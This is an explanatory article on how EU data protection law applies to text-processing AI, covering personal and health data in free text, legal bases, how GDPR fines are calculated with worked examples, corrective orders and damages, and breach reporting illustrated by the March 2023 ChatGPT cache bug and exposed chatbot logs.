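# Data protection law and text-processing AI: fines, breach reporting and anonymisation

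## Personal data in text and the law that governs it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on handling information about people. The EU adopted it in 2016 to replace a 1995 directive, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. As a regulation, it binds companies, public bodies and individuals directly, without needing national legislation, though member states may fill in some details. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway also apply it, and the United Kingdom kept a close copy when it left the EU. Organisations that break the rules risk fines, and those that lose control of data may have to tell a regulator within days.

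The GDPR covers the "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting, storing, reading, sorting and deleting it, and has no rules specific to text. An NLP system (software that processes human language, from a simple name detector to a large language model) does most of these things to emails, medical notes, chat messages and web pages. People put many details about themselves and others in such text.

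### Who has to comply

The GDPR applies to any organisation with an establishment in the EU, wherever its servers are and wherever the people in its data live, so an Estonian company that labels Kenyan chat messages has to follow it. It also applies to firms with no office in the EU if they offer goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU or monitor the behaviour of people there. A website does not count as an offer to people in the EU merely because they can open it. People's nationality does not matter. A Californian chatbot company that advertises in France and takes payment in euros has GDPR duties to a Brazilian student in Lyon but not to a French citizen who signs up while living in Chicago.

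The law does not apply to people acting for purely personal or household reasons, so a mother who emails a travel company about her son does not have to give anyone a privacy notice, but the company does. Police work comes under a separate directive. Some rules are relaxed for academic research, but it has no general exemption.

For everyone else, the duties depend on role. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and bears most of the duties. A processor, such as a cloud host or model provider under contract, handles the data on the controller's behalf and may act only on the controller's documented instructions. These roles depend more on what the parties do than on what their contract calls them. A model provider that uses its customers' messages to train its own next model becomes a controller for that training, because it has chosen its own purpose for the data.

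Two organisations can also share the role of controller. In 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the operator of a Facebook fan page was jointly responsible with Facebook for the processing behind the page's visitor statistics, although the operator saw only anonymous totals. The case arose under the 1995 directive, but the GDPR kept the same definition of a controller, and the CJEU's reading of the GDPR binds national courts and authorities.

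Independent national regulators called supervisory authorities, such as Italy's Garante and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), enforce the law. They take complaints, investigate and issue fines. A company active in several countries deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its main EU establishment, which is Ireland for many American technology companies. The authorities agree on common guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

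### Four kinds of data, and one message

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The CJEU interprets this definition broadly. In 2017 it held that a candidate's exam script is the candidate's personal data, including the examiner's comments in the margin.

Article 9 of the GDPR gives stricter protection to special-category data, which are data on health, genetics, sex life, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, and biometric data used to identify a person. Even a passing remark can contain such data. In its 2003 *Lindqvist* judgment, the CJEU held that a Swedish parish volunteer's web page contained health data because it mentioned that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time.

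In pseudonymised data, a substitute such as a customer number replaces each direct identifier, but a key kept elsewhere still links the substitute to the person. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, from which nobody can identify a person by any means reasonably likely to be used.

In a table these distinctions are fairly easy to apply. A travel company's bookings table has one column for names and another for amounts paid, and the company chose every column. Free text, meaning text written without fixed fields, offers no such help. Take an invented message to a company that runs school trips:

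> Refund for Jana Nováková, please. Our son, 9, started chemotherapy in Brno on 3 May and the school choir trip is off.

| Words in the message | Kind of data | Whom they concern |
|---|---|---|
| Jana Nováková | direct identifier: a detail that names a person by itself | the mother |
| refund | ordinary personal data | the mother |
| our son | a family tie that leads from her name to the boy | the son, the mother and a second parent |
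| 9; Brno; 3 May; school choir trip | quasi-identifiers: details that identify a person only in combination | the son |
| started chemotherapy | health data, a special category | the son |

Even the direct identifier, the name Jana Nováková, is weaker than it looks, because it is about as common as Czech names get and a great many women must share it. The quasi-identifiers may be more identifying. Brno has about 400,000 inhabitants and so perhaps 4,000 children aged nine. About one child in 7,000 develops cancer each year, so the city should see fewer than one new patient of that age annually. Its hospitals also treat children from the surrounding region, which might bring the number to a handful, and the date then narrows it to one. Someone who knows the boy, such as his choir teacher, could recognise him without these estimates.

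So if the company deletes "Jana Nováková", the son remains about as identifiable as before to anyone who knows the family. The message describes his illness, although it doesn't name him and he never wrote to anyone. It is also unclear from the text who wrote the message. Jana may have, or the boy's other parent may have asked for a refund in her name, in which case "our" includes a person about whom the company knows nothing else. The company now holds a child's diagnosis, which nobody designing a bookings table would have included a column for.

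A single sensitive detail can have legal consequences for the whole message. In 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the CJEU ruled on companies that collect sensitive and ordinary data as one block and cannot separate them at the time. It held that the ban in Article 9 of the GDPR covers the whole block if it contains even one sensitive item, unless one of the article's exceptions applies. Free text is almost always a block of this kind. How strictly the ruling applies to a firm that merely opens its inbox is debatable, because Meta was gathering data about people's visits to other websites on a huge scale.

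### The six legal bases

Under Article 6, processing personal data is lawful only if at least one of six grounds applies:

- consent, where the person has freely agreed to a specific use and can withdraw at any time;
- contract, where the controller needs the data to perform a contract with that person, or to take steps the person asked for before entering one;
- legal obligation, where EU or national law requires the processing, as tax law does for records of refunds;
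- vital interests, where someone's life or physical safety depends on it;
- public task, where a body acts in the public interest or under official authority that the law gives it;
- legitimate interests, where the controller or a third party has a legitimate interest, needs the data to pursue it, and the rights and interests of the person do not outweigh it. Public authorities cannot use this ground for their official tasks.

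Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR, and although it is listed first, it has no priority over the other five. Some NLP papers wrongly state that the GDPR always requires consent from the people whose data a text collection contains. The mistake probably arises because university ethics boards ask for informed consent, a separate EU directive requires consent for most cookies, and explicit consent is listed first among the ten exceptions in Article 9.

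Consent is often the least workable of the six lawful bases for processing text. Jana can consent for herself, and as a parent she can generally consent for a nine-year-old, but a customer who complains about a neighbour cannot consent for the neighbour. People can also withdraw consent, and the developer then has to find their sentences in the training data.

*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the EU's reform plans, says that companies training AI models often rely on legitimate interests instead, though the legal footing has been in dispute. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted this basis, at least in summary proceedings, when it refused in May 2025 to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The controller must still weigh the interests involved before it starts, for the data it actually has, and people may object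 afterwards. Anyone who processes special-category data also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 on top of a legal basis, and a legitimate commercial interest is not among them.

### The message inside an NLP system

Suppose the travel company is based in Prague and uses an NLP system that an American provider runs for it. The company is the controller and the provider is its processor. The duties change as the message moves along.

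The company needs a legal basis for collecting the data of each person in the message. For Jana, who bought the trip, the contract is enough. Her son bought nothing, so for him the company would have to rely on its legitimate interest in settling the request. The company also needs an Article 9 exception for the information about chemotherapy, and having a contract is not one. The exception for legal claims, which covers out-of-court procedures, is probably the closest fit; otherwise the company must ask for explicit consent. It must also give Jana a privacy notice. In principle it must give her son one within a month, because his data came from someone else, unless informing him would take disproportionate effort.

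Labelling means that people read the message and tag it, say as "refund, medical reason", so that a model can learn from the tags. This is a new purpose, so unless the company obtains consent for it, it must check that the purpose is compatible with the original one, considering the link between the two, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the likely consequences and the safeguards. An outside labelling firm is a further processor and needs its own contract, and if its staff work outside the EU, the rules on international transfers apply. Data minimisation limits processing to what is necessary for the purpose, and someone who sorts refund requests by type does not need Jana's name or the mention of Brno.

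Training raises the hardest question of the five stages. The company can try to rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, and must then respect objections. But the legal-claims exception that may have covered the refund does not cover improving software, and it is not obvious which other exception would, apart from explicit consent. Removing the health detail before training is the simplest solution, provided the company can find it. Training on health data at large scale also requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks that the controller must finish before training begins. Whether the finished model contains personal data is a separate dispute.

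When the system answers, accuracy and confidentiality matter most. A reply that attributes the chemotherapy to Jana contains inaccurate personal data about her, and a reply that mentions it to another customer discloses her son's illness. If the system refuses the refund with no human involved, Article 22 may also apply. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It is debatable whether losing the price of a choir trip is significant enough, but there would be much less doubt about a refused insurance claim.

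Logging is the stage developers are most likely to forget. For debugging or billing, systems commonly store the message, the answer and the full text sent to the model. The company may keep these records only as long as that purpose requires, so the log needs a deletion date, and it must secure them in proportion to the risk. If Jana asks for a copy of her data or for its erasure, her request covers the logs as well as the customer file. If the logs leak, the company may have to report a breach. At every stage, it must be able to show that it complied, which is hard if it does not know where its copies of the message are.

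### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws. Among other changes, it would narrow the definition of personal data and extend the deadline for reporting a breach to the authority from 72 to 96 hours.

The package follows the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council, where the national governments sit, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* sets out. Each first settles its own position, then negotiators from both work out a common text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues, and both institutions vote on the result. A companion proposal on the AI Act, the EU's separate law on artificial intelligence, moved faster and has been in force since July 2026, as Cornelißen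 reports. News that "the Omnibus" has become law refers to this companion proposal, which did not change the GDPR.

The Council took eleven months to agree its position on the Digital Omnibus. The Commission presented the proposal to a Council working group two days after publishing it, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, and the governments were due to agree a position in late June 2026. The item came off the agenda because Germany and seven other states wanted more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the trade association AAVIT. The governments reached agreement on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Unlike the Commission's proposal, the Council's text keeps the GDPR's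 existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

The Parliament is further behind. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the file, and by 12 October its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and the cookie rules, according to *Ranking* by noyb, a privacy campaign group that opposes much of the package. Rudl expects a position in February 2027, but that may be optimistic. In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, a bulletin from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament's talks had paused over divisions inside its largest group, the European People's Party. The federation lobbies on the file, but it wants the reform to pass and would have little reason to invent a delay.

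Trilogues cannot start until the Parliament has a position, and any line of the Council's text may still change until they end, as Cornelißen points out. The current GDPR, with its definition of personal data and its 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches, applies until both institutions adopt a common text and it takes effect.

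## How fines are set

Article 83 of the GDPR sets two ceilings for fines and no minimum. The lower ceiling is €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. It applies mostly to breaches of organisational duties such as security and record-keeping. The higher ceiling is €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher, and applies to breaches of the rules on whether and how anyone may use personal data. The percentages exceed the fixed amounts only when turnover is above €500 million, so all companies below that level face the same ceilings.

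Most of the mistakes that the maker of an NLP system can make are easy to place:

| Mistake | Articles | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Training on messages without a legal basis, or on health details without an Article 9 exception | 6, 9 | €20m or 4% |
| Keeping chat logs longer than their purpose requires | 5 | €20m or 4% |
| Giving people no privacy notice, or ignoring their requests for access or erasure | 12–22 | €20m or 4% |
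| Sending messages to labellers outside the EU without safeguards | 44–49 | €20m or 4% |
| Disobeying an authority's order | 58 | €20m or 4% |
| Securing the logs badly | 32 | €10m or 2% |
| Reporting a leak late or not at all | 33, 34 | €10m or 2% |
| Collecting more text by default than the system needs | 25 | €10m or 2% |
| Skipping the impact assessment | 35 | €10m or 2% |
| Using a model provider without a proper contract | 28 | €10m or 2% |

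The line between the lower and higher ceilings is less firm than the table suggests. Article 5 contains general principles, such as confidentiality and data minimisation, that overlap with the specific duties in later articles. An authority can treat a badly secured log as a breach of Article 32 alone, or of Article 5 as well, in which case the higher ceiling applies. The Berlin authority did something similar in 2019 when it fined a landlord under both Article 25 and Article 5 over an archive of tenant records. Developers could therefore face the higher ceiling for any breach that also violates a principle.

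### The EDPB's method

Each supervisory authority sets its own fines, except in Denmark, where the courts impose them. To make fines more consistent, the authorities agreed on a common method in the EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023).

The authority first works out how many separate acts it is punishing. Several operations can form one act if they result from a single decision and are close in purpose, place, time and the people concerned. In the EDPB's example, a data broker makes a single decision to collect shoppers' purchase histories, tell nobody and ignore access requests. The broker has committed several infringements in one act, so under Article 83(3) the total fine may not exceed the limit for the most serious one. The lesser infringements still increase the fine within that limit. Separate acts get separate fines, with no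 common limit on the total.

For each act, the authority then judges how serious the infringement is, based on its nature and duration, the number of people affected, the damage they suffered, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the company acted deliberately. The starting amount is between 0 and 10% of the ceiling for low seriousness, between 10 and 20% for medium, and between 20 and 100% for high.

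The EDPB's invented cases illustrate these bands. A web shop that answers 5% of its 1,000 yearly access requests up to three months late is at the low level. A hospital whose staff could still open patient files from their former departments is at the medium level. The hospital could trace only 16 improper viewings, but 20,000 files containing health data were accessible to these staff. A telephone company that gives telemarketers the numbers of 4 million customers, against the advice of its own data protection officer, is at the high level. Authorities have most of their discretion at this level, because it covers four-fifths of the whole scale.

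The starting amount would ruin small companies, so the authority may scale it down according to turnover:

| Annual turnover | Share of the starting amount that remains |
|---|---|
| up to €2m | 0.2–0.4% |
| €2m to €10m | 0.3–2% |
| €10m to €50m | 1.5–10% |
| €50m to €100m | 8–20% |
| €100m to €250m | 15–50% |
| €250m to €500m | 40–100% |
| above €500m | all of it |

These reductions are large. In an EDPB example, a dating app with a turnover of €500,000 sells its users' sensitive data. The starting amount is between €4 million and €20 million, and the authority cuts it to 0.25% of that, or €10,000 to €50,000. Companies with a turnover above €500 million get no reduction because the percentage ceiling already reflects their size.

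The authority next adjusts for the company's conduct before and after the infringement. A recent fine for something similar raises the amount, and profit from the infringement may raise it too. A clean record is neutral, because obeying the law is the norm. Ordinary cooperation with the investigation is also neutral, as is reporting a breach, since the GDPR requires it. To get a reduction, a company has to do something extra, preferably before it knows that anyone is investigating. In another EDPB example, a car rental platform leaks copies of driving licences. It helps its customers replace them and refunds the fees, and its fine falls from €260,000 to €225,000.

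In the last two steps, the authority checks that the fine does not exceed the ceiling, and then whether it is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. It can still lower the fine, or raise it to deter others. A company that claims it cannot pay has to produce five years of accounts and show that the fine would irretrievably endanger its survival.

The EDPB stresses that setting a fine is not a matter of arithmetic. Authorities need not publish the starting amount or the weight they gave to each factor, so outsiders can seldom work out how a particular fine was set.

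### The same leak at two companies

Suppose two chatbot companies act identically, but one has a turnover of €100 million and the other €3 billion. Both store their users' chats for a year to improve their products, with no legal basis. Thousands of the messages mention symptoms and medicines, and no Article 9 exception covers them. An outsider then copies the logs by a method that reasonable security would not have stopped. Both companies warn their users and delete the logs before any investigation begins, but they tell the authority nine days after noticing the leak instead of within 72 hours. Both had also paid a fine two years earlier for keeping chats too long.

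Their lawyers would argue that the logging and the late report are one act, because the leak concerned the very logs that the company should not have kept. The argument is probably too weak. The decision to log and the failure to report lie a year apart and have different causes, and the EDPB warns authorities not to assume a link easily. In its own examples, a failure to report a breach is always a separate act, although there the leaked data had nothing to do with the other infringements. On this view each company gets two fines:

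| | €100 million company | €3 billion company |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for the logging | €20m | €120m (4%) |
| Ceiling for the late report | €10m | €60m (2%) |
| Logging: high seriousness, 25% of the ceiling | €5m | €30m |
| Late report: low seriousness, 5% of the ceiling | €500,000 | €3m |
| After the adjustment for turnover | €1m and €100,000 (20%) | €30m and €3m (no change) |
| Logging, plus 30% for the repeat and minus 10% for the prompt help | €1.2m | €36m |
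| Both fines together | €1.3m | €39m |

The percentages are judgement calls. The logging belongs in the high band because the messages were private, many concerned health, and chats are the company's core business. It belongs near the bottom of that band because the company was merely careless and sold nothing. In a comparable EDPB example, the fine for a social media firm that sold sensitive data starts at 50%. An authority might also rate the late report as medium, given the health data, in which case the larger company's fine for it would start at €6 million or more.

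A turnover of exactly €100 million falls on the boundary between two rows of the reduction table. The rows overlap between 15 and 20%, so 20% is a defensible choice. Because 20% of €20 million is 4% of €100 million, this choice also puts the smaller company on the same scale as the larger one, and both pay 1.3% of their turnover. Without the reduction, the smaller company would owe €6.5 million, or 6.5% of its turnover.

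Actual fines may well be lower than those in the table. In December 2020, Ireland's DPC fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a breach late and documenting it badly, when Twitter's turnover was about $3 billion. The method gives nearly seven times as much for the late report alone. The decision came before the guidelines, which partly explains the gap, but it is still a reason not to treat the table as a forecast.

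The "preceding financial year" is the year before the authority's decision, whenever the infringement took place. This matters particularly to young AI companies, because investigations can last for years and sales can grow a lot in that time. The two companies in the example could therefore be the same company, which broke the law when it had €100 million in sales and received its fine when it had €3 billion.

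### Whose turnover counts

The relevant turnover can also be that of the group that owns the company. In the CJEU's *ILVA A/S* (2025), Danish prosecutors accused a chain of furniture shops of breaking data retention rules for at least 350,000 former customers. ILVA had a turnover of about €241 million, and its owner, the Lars Larsen Group, about €881 million. The prosecutors asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner (about €201,000), partly based on the group's turnover. The city court in Aarhus found that ILVA had been negligent, but refused to count the group's turnover because only ILVA was accused, and fined it 100,000 kroner (about €13,400).

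On appeal, a higher Danish court asked the CJEU what "undertaking" means in Article 83. The CJEU answered that the word has the same meaning as in EU competition law, where it covers a whole economic unit, even one made up of several legally separate companies. The maximum fine therefore depends on the group's turnover. For ILVA, this raised the maximum from €20 million to about €35 million, but the increase hardly mattered because the prosecutors wanted less than 1% of the higher figure.

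The ruling affects the amount of the fine more than its ceiling. The CJEU treated the two separately, and a large parent does not automatically mean a large fine. But it also said that a fine can be effective, proportionate and dissuasive only if it reflects the recipient's real economic capacity, and that an authority must consider the group when assessing that capacity. Under the EDPB's method, a €100 million chatbot company inside a €3 billion group loses its reduction, and its starting amount for the logging rises from €1 million to €30 million. That is 30% of its own sales, and only the final check on proportionality could reduce it.

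Whether two companies form one unit depends on who makes the decisions. If a parent owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary, the authority may presume that the parent controls it unless the companies prove otherwise. For smaller stakes, the EDPB explains, the authority has to show that the parent actually exercised decisive influence. Large cloud companies often hold minority stakes in AI developers, but a minority stake alone does not add the investor's turnover to the developer's.

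### Intent, negligence and the honest mistake

Deutsche Wohnen is a Berlin landlord with about 163,000 flats. Its group kept tenants' identity papers and their tax, social security and health insurance details in a filing system. In 2017, Berlin's data protection authority told the company to delete what it no longer needed. The company answered that this was technically and legally impossible, and in 2019 the authority fined it about €14.4 million. A Berlin court threw out the fine, holding that German law required the authority to attribute the offence to a particular person in the company's management.

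In *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), the CJEU held that an authority may fine a company directly, without identifying the employee at fault and even if management did not know about the infringement. But the company must have broken the law intentionally or negligently. The court rejected the argument of the German, Estonian and Norwegian governments and the Council that member states could allow fines without fault. This was partly because Article 83 lists intent and negligence among the factors for deciding fines and does not mention liability without them, and because companies in some countries would otherwise face stricter rules than their competitors elsewhere.

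Suppose the Prague travel company deletes the names from its refund messages, concludes that the rest is anonymous, and trains a model on it. Jana Nováková's son is still recognisable, so the company has used a child's health data without an Article 9 exception, whatever it believed. Whether it can be fined depends on how it came to believe the text was anonymous.

The CJEU allows a fine where a company "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", whether or not it knew it was breaking the GDPR. If the company only ran a name detector over the messages, it was almost certainly negligent. The EDPB counts failing to check published information for personal data, and failing to adopt a policy, as signs of negligence. The company is in a much better position if it had colleagues try to recognise people in a sample, removed the dates and places that gave them away, wrote down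 the results and limited who could see the text. If somebody later identified the boy through a source nobody could have foreseen, it is hard to say that the company must have known.

Evidence from tests looks safer to rely on than legal advice. The CJEU took its legal test from *Schenker*, a 2013 competition case in which Austrian freight forwarders were not excused by legal advice that their price agreement was lawful. A mistake about anonymity may deserve more leniency because it is partly a mistake about facts, such as what other data exist and who could obtain them, but it is uncertain how courts will treat it.

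In the EDPB's method, a low degree of negligence is at best neutral and does not reduce the fine. In a companion ruling on the same day, reported by JD Supra, the CJEU held that a controller is responsible for infringements by its processor unless the processor departed from their agreement. So if the travel company hires an outside firm to remove the names and the firm does it badly, the authority can still fine the travel company. Once somebody shows the company that its text identifies people, it no longer has an excuse and has to stop using the text.

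### Orders and damages

A fine is one of ten corrective powers in Article 58(2). An authority can also warn or reprimand a company, order it to bring its processing into line with the law, restrict or ban the processing, and order it to erase data. It may use these measures alongside a fine or instead of one. Article 58 does not make orders depend on fault, so even the travel company that did everything reasonable may have to delete its training text. In 2024 the CJEU held that an authority can order the erasure of unlawfully processed data even if the people it concerns have not asked for it.

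Large cases usually combine a fine with an order. The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) describes the two best-known examples. In May 2023 the DPC fined Meta a record €1.2 billion and gave it five months to suspend its transfers of European data to the United States. In April 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million and gave it six months to comply or else suspend its transfers to China.

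People who suffer damage, financial or not, can also sue under Article 82, which has no ceiling. In September 2025 the CJEU held that fear or annoyance can be enough, but the claimant has to prove the feeling and its connection to the infringement. The case concerned a job applicant whose salary negotiations a German bank had sent to the wrong person. The English Court of Appeal ruled in a case about misaddressed pension statements that claims need not reach any threshold of seriousness, although the fear must be objectively justified. Awards are small. Ireland's Supreme Court expects them to be "very, very modest", and Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for users who only lost control of their data when outsiders scraped Facebook.

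For most model developers, the order is the heaviest of the three sanctions. The fine in the worked example came to 1.3% of annual turnover, but a three-month ban from the EU market would cost a developer that makes a quarter of its sales there about 6%. An order can also arrive sooner than a fine. Italy's Garante stopped the companion chatbot Replika from using Italian users' data two years before it fined its developer. An erasure order is worse still if it covers the trained model, because deleting rows from a log is easy but removing their influence from a model may require retraining it without them.

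The argument against this view is that authorities rarely enforce their orders in full. Orders must be proportionate and usually come with a deadline. Meta never had to stop its transfers, because the European Commission approved a new legal framework for them within two months of the decision. But Meta's case is a poor guide to what would happen to a small developer, because Meta had a large legal department and the Commission was working on its problem. A small developer may not have the money to rebuild its system before the deadline.

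Damages can exceed both when a small company leaks the chats of many people, because they grow with the number of victims regardless of turnover. If the €100 million company leaked the chats of 200,000 users and each received €100, it would owe €20 million, about fifteen times the fine. That would require nearly everyone to claim and to prove their distress. If one user in twenty did so, the company would owe €1 million. DLA Piper expects more group claims, and if they become routine, the companies with the largest logs will face the greatest risk.

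### Totals, and ceilings elsewhere

European authorities issued 2,161 fines in 2025, 499 of them in Germany (GRC Report, *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*). The fines totalled €1,145,760,374, according to the EDPB's annual figures as reported by PPC Land (2026). Some are under appeal (Hayes Solicitors, *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*), so the total may fall. DLA Piper's survey, which includes the UK and covers the year to late January 2026, gives a similar total of €1.2 billion, and €7.1 billion since 2018. Nine of the ten largest fines since 2018 were against big technology companies.

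The yearly total is a poor guide to the risk for an ordinary company, because the TikTok fine accounts for nearly half of it. Another €475 million comes from two French fines, on Google and Shein, which were mainly about cookies and were issued under rules other than the GDPR. Without those three decisions, the average fine is about €65,000.

The United Kingdom's maximum fines are £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover for the lower tier, and £17.5 million or 4% for the higher tier, but its regulator uses these powers far less than EU regulators do. Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn* puts the total of British GDPR fines since 2018 at about £65 million.

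China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (roughly €6 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations. The law does not specify whether this means worldwide turnover. For the €3 billion company, 5% of worldwide turnover would be €150 million, compared with the EU maximum of €120 million. Chinese regulators can also close the business or revoke its licence, and fine the responsible managers up to 1 million yuan each. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan under this and two other laws, about as much as Meta's record fine in Europe. They also fined two of its executives 1 million yuan each.

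## What counts as a data breach and when it must be reported

Under Article 4(12) of the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or lets someone see it without authorisation. A company that trains a model on customer messages without a legal basis violates the GDPR, but this is not a data breach and the company does not have to report itself. Emailing one customer's complaint to another is a breach, even if everything else the company does is lawful.

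The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) distinguish breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A leak is a breach of confidentiality. A company that loses its only copy of a message archive has also had a breach, as has a hospital whose doctors cannot open their notes for an afternoon because of a power failure, though downtime for planned maintenance does not count.

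### The timeline in Articles 33 and 34

| Step | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Processor tells the controller | The processor becomes aware of a breach | Without undue delay |
| Controller tells the supervisory authority | The controller becomes aware of a breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Without undue delay, and within 72 hours where feasible |
| Controller tells the people affected | The breach is likely to result in a high risk to them | Without undue delay |
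| Controller records the breach | Any breach, including those it need not report | None stated |

A processor only has to establish that a breach has happened and tell every controller affected. It does not have to assess the risk. The EDPB considers the controller aware, in principle, once the processor has told it, so a delay by the processor does not use up the controller's 72 hours, though the processor may violate Article 33. The GDPR sets no limit in hours for processors, so a contract with a model provider should set one. The contract can also let the provider file the report, but the controller remains legally responsible for it.

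A controller becomes "aware" when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. It may investigate for a short time before then, and the time limit for reporting does not start until it is aware. For example, if a customer forwards a fraudulent email that quotes his real bookings, the company becomes aware when it checks its systems and finds an intruder. If a stranger sends the company another customer's messages, it is aware as soon as it receives them. A company cannot postpone awareness by ignoring an alert, because the authority may treat that as a failure to report.

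The report must describe the breach, the approximate numbers of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the countermeasures, and name someone the authority can contact. Article 33(4) lets the controller supply this information in phases, and the EDPB recommends reporting early when the controller knows a breach has occurred but not its extent. There is no penalty for a false alarm. For example, a controller that reports a lost USB key and then finds it misfiled in its office can update the report. If the first report comes after 72 hours, the controller must explain the delay.

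A company whose main establishment is in an EU member state reports a breach to that state's authority. A company that has EU users but no EU establishment must report to the authority of every member state where affected people live, even if it has appointed a representative in one of them. A small American chatbot maker could therefore have to file more than two dozen reports within three days.

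The most useful exception is for encrypted data. If a thief steals a properly encrypted laptop, the key is safe and the company has a backup, a risk to people is unlikely and the company need not report the theft. It must reconsider if the key later leaks or someone finds a flaw in the encryption. Some products encrypt a device only once it is switched off, so a laptop stolen in stand-by mode may be readable. The exception covers less for NLP systems, because the software has to decrypt messages to work with them, and an attacker who gets in through a chatbot can read the same plain text.

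When the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected, directly and in plain language, and advise them on how to protect themselves. It must send this message separately, not as part of a regular newsletter. The controller does not have to contact people if the data were unintelligible to outsiders or if it has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it must make a public announcement instead. If health data appear online, the controller may, in exceptional cases, have to warn people before it reports to the authority. The authority can also order the controller to tell people.

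### Exposed logs

Developers sometimes leave a chatbot's logs in storage that anyone with the address can open. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found an open database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that held more than a million log entries, including users' chats.

An exposed log is clearly a breach if an outsider has opened it. If reliable access records show that nobody did, the company had a security weakness, but arguably no disclosure and so no breach. Often the company has no such records. The EDPB expects a company that loses an unencrypted USB key to report it even if it cannot tell whether anyone read the contents, because the company has lost the data. An exposed log was never lost in that sense, but reporting is still the safer choice, because a company without access records can hardly show that a risk is unlikely.

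### ChatGPT on 20 March 2023

Showing one user's chats to another is an unauthorised disclosure under any reading of the definition. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains the best-documented case.

ChatGPT kept copies of user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, to avoid querying its main database every time. Its servers shared a pool of connections to this cache, and each connection returned answers in the order it received requests. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the next request on that connection could receive that answer instead. Usually the answer was of the wrong type and the user got an error message, but if the type matched, the user got somebody else's data. The bug was in redis-py, an open-source library, and had little effect until 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March, when OpenAI made a server change that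 caused a spike in cancelled requests.

Some users then saw titles from another user's chat history, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. For nine hours, the bug may also have exposed payment information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in that period. A user who opened the subscription page could see another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. Some confirmation emails with the card type and last four digits also went to the wrong people. Full card numbers were not exposed.

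OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug and published an explanation the same week. It believes that strangers saw very few people's data, because they had to open a misdirected email or one particular page during those hours. It wrote to the affected subscribers about their payment information. In its explanation, OpenAI did not mention reporting the breach to a regulator, and Italy's Garante later fined the company partly for failing to report it.

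The duty to report seems clear. Names, home addresses and partial card details are useful to fraudsters, so the breach was not unlikely to put people at risk, even if few were affected. It was less obvious where OpenAI should have reported, because it had no EU establishment at the time and the EDPB adopted its current wording on reports by such companies on 28 March, eight days after the incident.

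The chat titles are harder to assess than the card details. It is easy to predict what a fraudster might do with a payment address, but a title could be "Birthday poem for Dad" or "Is this lump cancer?", and OpenAI would have had to read each one to know. A stranger who saw only titles would often not have known whose they were, which reduces the risk but does not remove it, since people put names in their questions.

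### Shared chats and repeated training text

Many chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. In the summer of 2025, search engines indexed thousands of ChatGPT conversations whose users had ticked a box to make them discoverable. Forbes reported soon afterwards that Google had also indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok, and that users had not been warned that this could happen.

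Whether this is a data breach is disputable. The provider could argue that the user chose to publish the chat and that no security measure failed. A confusing button would then fall under Article 25, which requires privacy-friendly default settings, and the provider would not have to report it. But someone who sends a link to a friend has not agreed to have the chat appear in search results, and disclosure beyond what the user agreed to is unauthorised in the ordinary sense of the word. The argument for a breach is weak in the ChatGPT case because users ticked a box. The Grok case looks much more like a breach, although "a breach of security" is still an awkward description of software that worked as its makers intended.

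A language model can also repeat passages of its training text. If the travel company trains its assistant on old refund requests and the assistant reveals to another customer that Jana Nováková's son had chemotherapy, this is very probably a breach, because the company had kept her message confidential. The EDPB counts internal processing that breaches security principles as a security incident, as well as attacks from outside.

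The answer is less clear for a model trained on public web pages that repeats somebody's address. The developer never promised to keep the page secret, and the EDPB gives the disclosure of already public data as an example that may not need a report. That reasoning is weaker if the person has since had the page taken down, because the model may then be the only remaining source of the address.

It is also harder to tell when the developer became aware of a breach in these cases. A screenshot of a chatbot giving someone's diagnosis proves little by itself, since models also invent such details. The developer has to search the training data for the passage before it can be reasonably certain that a breach occurred, and if it cannot do so, it may struggle to show that it investigated promptly.

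### What 200,000 messages contain

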